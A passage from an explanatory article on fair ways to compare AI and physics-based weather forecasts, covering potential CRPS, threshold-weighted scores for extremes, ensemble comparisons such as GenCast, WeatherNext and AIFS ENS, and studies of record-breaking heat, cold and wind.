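The score depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model that had forecast 0, 1, 2 and 40 °C would also get 0.25 °C. A constant bias therefore has no effect, nor does shrinking every forecast's departure from normal by the same factor. The score is zero if the outcome never falls when the forecast rises, and it can never be worse than climatology's.

The evaluator repeats the calculation for each grid point, variable and lead time, then averages over the globe. Gneiting and colleagues did this for 2020, with about 730 forecasts per grid point. In their main comparison, HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all started from ECMWF's operational analysis, which also served as the truth for scoring. GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for sea-level pressure, temperature and wind speed at all five lead times from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally scored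 better than HRES for pressure and wind but worse for temperature.

When Gneiting and colleagues applied the measure to an older benchmark, with models from around 2020, the physics-based models were clearly better, so the measure does not automatically favour learned models.

Gneiting and colleagues also compared the potential CRPS of HRES with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble. Across grid points, the two were almost perfectly correlated and close to equal, though potential CRPS was somewhat lower at one day and higher at seven and ten days. They had expected two opposing effects. Fitting the distributions to the same outcomes used to score them lowers potential CRPS, while lacking the ensemble's information about the day's uncertainty raises it. The close match therefore depends partly on these effects offsetting each other, which may not happen for another model or a smaller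 sample.

### What potential CRPS leaves out

Potential CRPS measures how good a forecast could become, so the raw forecast may be much worse. It is also computed for one variable at one place and lead time, so a good value does not imply a good energy score.

Isotonic regression can undo damping, but it also can't remove the random detail in a single realistic run. In the earlier example, half the variance is predictable. If the standard deviation of the climate is c, one run of a perfect model has a potential CRPS of 0.489c, whether damped or not. The exact conditional mean, which the average of many such runs approaches, has a potential CRPS of 0.399c. This is 18 per cent better, although both forecasts come from the same perfect model. A network trained on squared error approximates that mean, so even after isotonic regression it keeps an advantage over HRES that does not imply a better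 model of the atmosphere. Comparing ensembles directly avoids this problem.

### A weighted version for extremes

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, extend potential CRPS to extremes. They fit the distributions as before but integrate the squared difference only above a threshold t:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_t(F,y)=\int_t^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

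For extreme cold, the integral is taken over values below the threshold instead. The score includes every day, and on days without an extreme, any forecast probability beyond the threshold adds to the penalty. If the threshold varies by month, it is first subtracted from both the forecast and the outcome.

A comparison of HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, another learned single-forecast model, used 702 start times in 2020 and ERA5 as the truth. The ranking changed little as the threshold rose. For monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, type of record and lead time. Results were broadly similar with the operational analysis as the truth.

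In-sample fitting is a greater concern here because records are rare. Biegert and colleagues therefore also fitted the distributions for HRES and Pangu-Weather to data from 2018 and 2019 and scored them on data from 2020. The ranking was largely the same at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but scores generally worsened more on the new data as the thresholds became more extreme.

### Results between ensembles

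The table lists four comparisons between operational or near-operational ensembles. In each, the system named first had the better CRPS.

| Systems | Members | Test period | Truth | CRPS estimator | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast, physics-based ensemble | 50, 50 | 2019 | ERA5 for GenCast, operational analysis for its rival | Matters little at equal sizes | Better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets |
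| WeatherNext 2, physics-based ensemble | 64, 50 | 2022 | Operational analysis | Fair | 25% for land temperature at three days |
| WeatherNext 3, WeatherNext 2 | 64, 64 | 2024 | Operational analysis | Uncorrected | About 5% at upper levels |
| WeatherNext 3, AIFS ENS | 64, 51 | July–August 2026 | Operational analysis, regridded differently | Uncorrected | About 10% at upper levels in the first week |

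In the GenCast preprint, Price and colleagues counted a target as won only if the difference was statistically significant. GenCast's share of wins rose to 99.8 per cent at lead times beyond 36 hours. The 1,320 targets are far from independent, however, since temperature forecasts at neighbouring heights and lead times tend to be right or wrong together. The forecasts were also scored against two different truths, which makes the results at early lead times hard to interpret. ECMWF has since refined its ensemble's grid from 0.2° to 0.1°, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

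WeatherNext 3's advantage over WeatherNext 2 is equivalent to about six hours of lead time. The comparison of WeatherNext 3 with the second version of AIFS ENS used both systems' operational forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Both systems, unlike WeatherNext 2, were trained partly on data from ECMWF's new physics-based system. At weather stations, AIFS ENS was about level with WeatherNext 2 for temperature and slightly worse for wind.

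The test is short, covering only six weeks of a single season. If score differences on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5, the 42 days are equivalent to about 14 independent ones. A 10 per cent advantage across all upper-air variables is unlikely to be chance, but small differences for individual variables could be chance. After allowing for differences in how the truth was regridded, Rasp and colleagues still found WeatherNext 3 ahead for most surface variables and lead times.

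### Two studies of record extremes

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on local records of heat, cold and wind. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated the margin by which records were broken, and their errors grew with that margin. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concludes that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

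In October, Wessel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for heat, finding that WeatherNext 2 and GenCast outperformed the physics-based ensemble. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its local record, the observed temperature exceeded the forecasts of every physics-based member made 36 and 12 hours earlier, but the learned ensembles assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

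Zhang and colleagues compared single forecasts and measured the size of errors when a record occurred. In their main comparison, they scored HRES against the operational analysis and the learned models against ERA5, but HRES also led in a second comparison that scored all the models against the same truth. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, scored them all against the same truth, and included every day in their main scores.

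### Why selecting extreme outcomes breaks propriety

Let Q be the true distribution and Q_t the same distribution restricted to outcomes above a threshold t. If the evaluator averages a proper score only over days when the outcome exceeded t, the expected score of a forecast P is S(P, Q_t) instead of S(P, Q). The forecast with the best expected score is then Q_t, which assigns probability 1 to an outcome above t. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

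The earlier temperature example shows the effect. The outcome is 0, 3 or 6 °C with equal probability, and 6 °C counts as extreme.

| Forecast issued every day | CRPS, extreme days only | CRPS, all days | Weighted CRPS above 5 °C, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 or 6 °C, equally likely | 1.667 | **1.333** | **0.222** |
| Always 6 °C | **0** | 3.000 | 0.667 |
| Always 3 °C | 3.000 | 2.000 | 0.333 |

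If forecasts are scored only on days when an extreme event occurred, a forecaster who predicts one every day gets a perfect score. The weighted CRPS also emphasizes extremes, but it penalizes false alarms, so the honest forecast scores best.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, applied several scores to the same single forecasts for 2022. All the models started from the analysis that served as the truth. Aurora is a learned model from Microsoft. For heat records over land, pooled over lead times from one to ten days, the results were:

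| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally had the lowest squared error on record days alone, but it did much worse than the learned models at longer lead times on a threshold-weighted squared error that includes all days. That weighted score is not neutral either, since it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when forecast and outcome lie equally far on either side of the threshold. HRES did not lead consistently on weighted potential CRPS. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mainly in calibration.

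Miss rates have the same weakness as other results computed only on record days. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, 39 to 45 per cent of records exceeded every physics-based ensemble member, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. The EMOS-corrected ensemble had a similarly low miss rate of 9 to 16 per cent, but it forecast records nearly 40 per cent too often at three days. The learned ensembles' lead on proper scores over all days is stronger evidence in their favour.

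### What selection does not explain

Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's success on record days to its being a single run, whereas a conditional mean is milder than many of the outcomes it averages. This can't be the whole explanation. A run drawn at random from the true distribution is on average no closer to the extreme than the mean is, even on record days, and its random scatter makes its squared error larger. Such a run would also lie above the ensemble mean on about half of the record days, but HRES did so on more than 80 per cent. HRES must have been warmer on these days for another reason, such as better information, a bias that happened to help, or a closer resemblance to the verifying analysis.

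*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of dataset used as truth greatly affects the results for temperature. It repeated the comparison with HRES for 2020. In forecasts made two days ahead for heat and cold records in ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against the operational analysis.

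For wind records, HRES had the smaller errors whichever ground truth was used. One possible cause is that learned models forecast the eastward and northward components separately. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, both components average zero, and so the speed calculated from those averages is also zero. Price and colleagues found a large negative bias in GraphCast's wind speed for this reason, but very little in GenCast's, whose members are not averages.

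Errors that grow with the size of a record do not prove that a model can't go beyond its training data, because even the exact conditional mean has such errors. Suppose the predictable and unpredictable parts of the temperature each have a standard deviation of 1 °C. The exact conditional mean is then on average 1.5 °C too low when the outcome is 3 °C above normal, and 2 °C too low when the outcome is 4 °C above normal.

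Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested four learned ensembles on record-breaking weather in 2022, using the fair weighted CRPS on a 1.5° grid. Three had 64 members and one had 32, while the physics-based ensemble had 50. With ERA5 as the truth, all four learned ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on heat records, by 18 to 34 per cent at two days and 2 to 10 per cent at ten days. On wind records, the three 64-member ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble and the 32-member one did worse.

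About 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's two-day gain for heat came from days without a record, when it assigned a lower probability to a record. Avoiding false alarms is an improvement, but it is different from predicting the records themselves more accurately. When the operational analysis was used as the truth, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally lost their lead for heat at the record threshold. The most extreme threshold leaves only 28 heat cases, too few for a firm conclusion.

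### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Choose a test period that none of the learned models saw in training. Use the same start dates, lead times and places for every system, and start each one from an analysis that was available in real time.
2. Compare ensembles with ensembles. Test raw forecasts against raw forecasts, then correct both sides with the same method, fitted to the same truth over the same earlier years. The method should not couple the members.
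3. Score all systems against one truth. Repeat the comparison with a second analysis and with station observations.
4. Compute the fair energy score for each variable over the whole area-weighted field and over smaller neighbourhoods. If the members are not independent draws, use the uncorrected score with equal ensemble sizes.
5. Compute the MAE of the median at each grid point, using random subsets of the larger ensemble to match the smaller one.
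6. Plot both scores and the spread term against lead time. Estimate the uncertainty of the score differences by resampling blocks of days, using the same blocks for every system.
7. Add a proper score that no developer used in training, and inspect individual members for artefacts.
8. For extremes, set the thresholds from past data and average a threshold-weighted score over all days. Report misses and false alarms separately.

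Comparing the ensembles both before and after post-processing also helps to explain why one scores better. If a learned ensemble leads on both scores before post-processing but loses that lead once both ensembles have been corrected, its advantage was mostly in bias and spread, which a weather service can fix. If the lead remains in both scores, this suggests that the learned model's forecasts contain more information about the coming weather.
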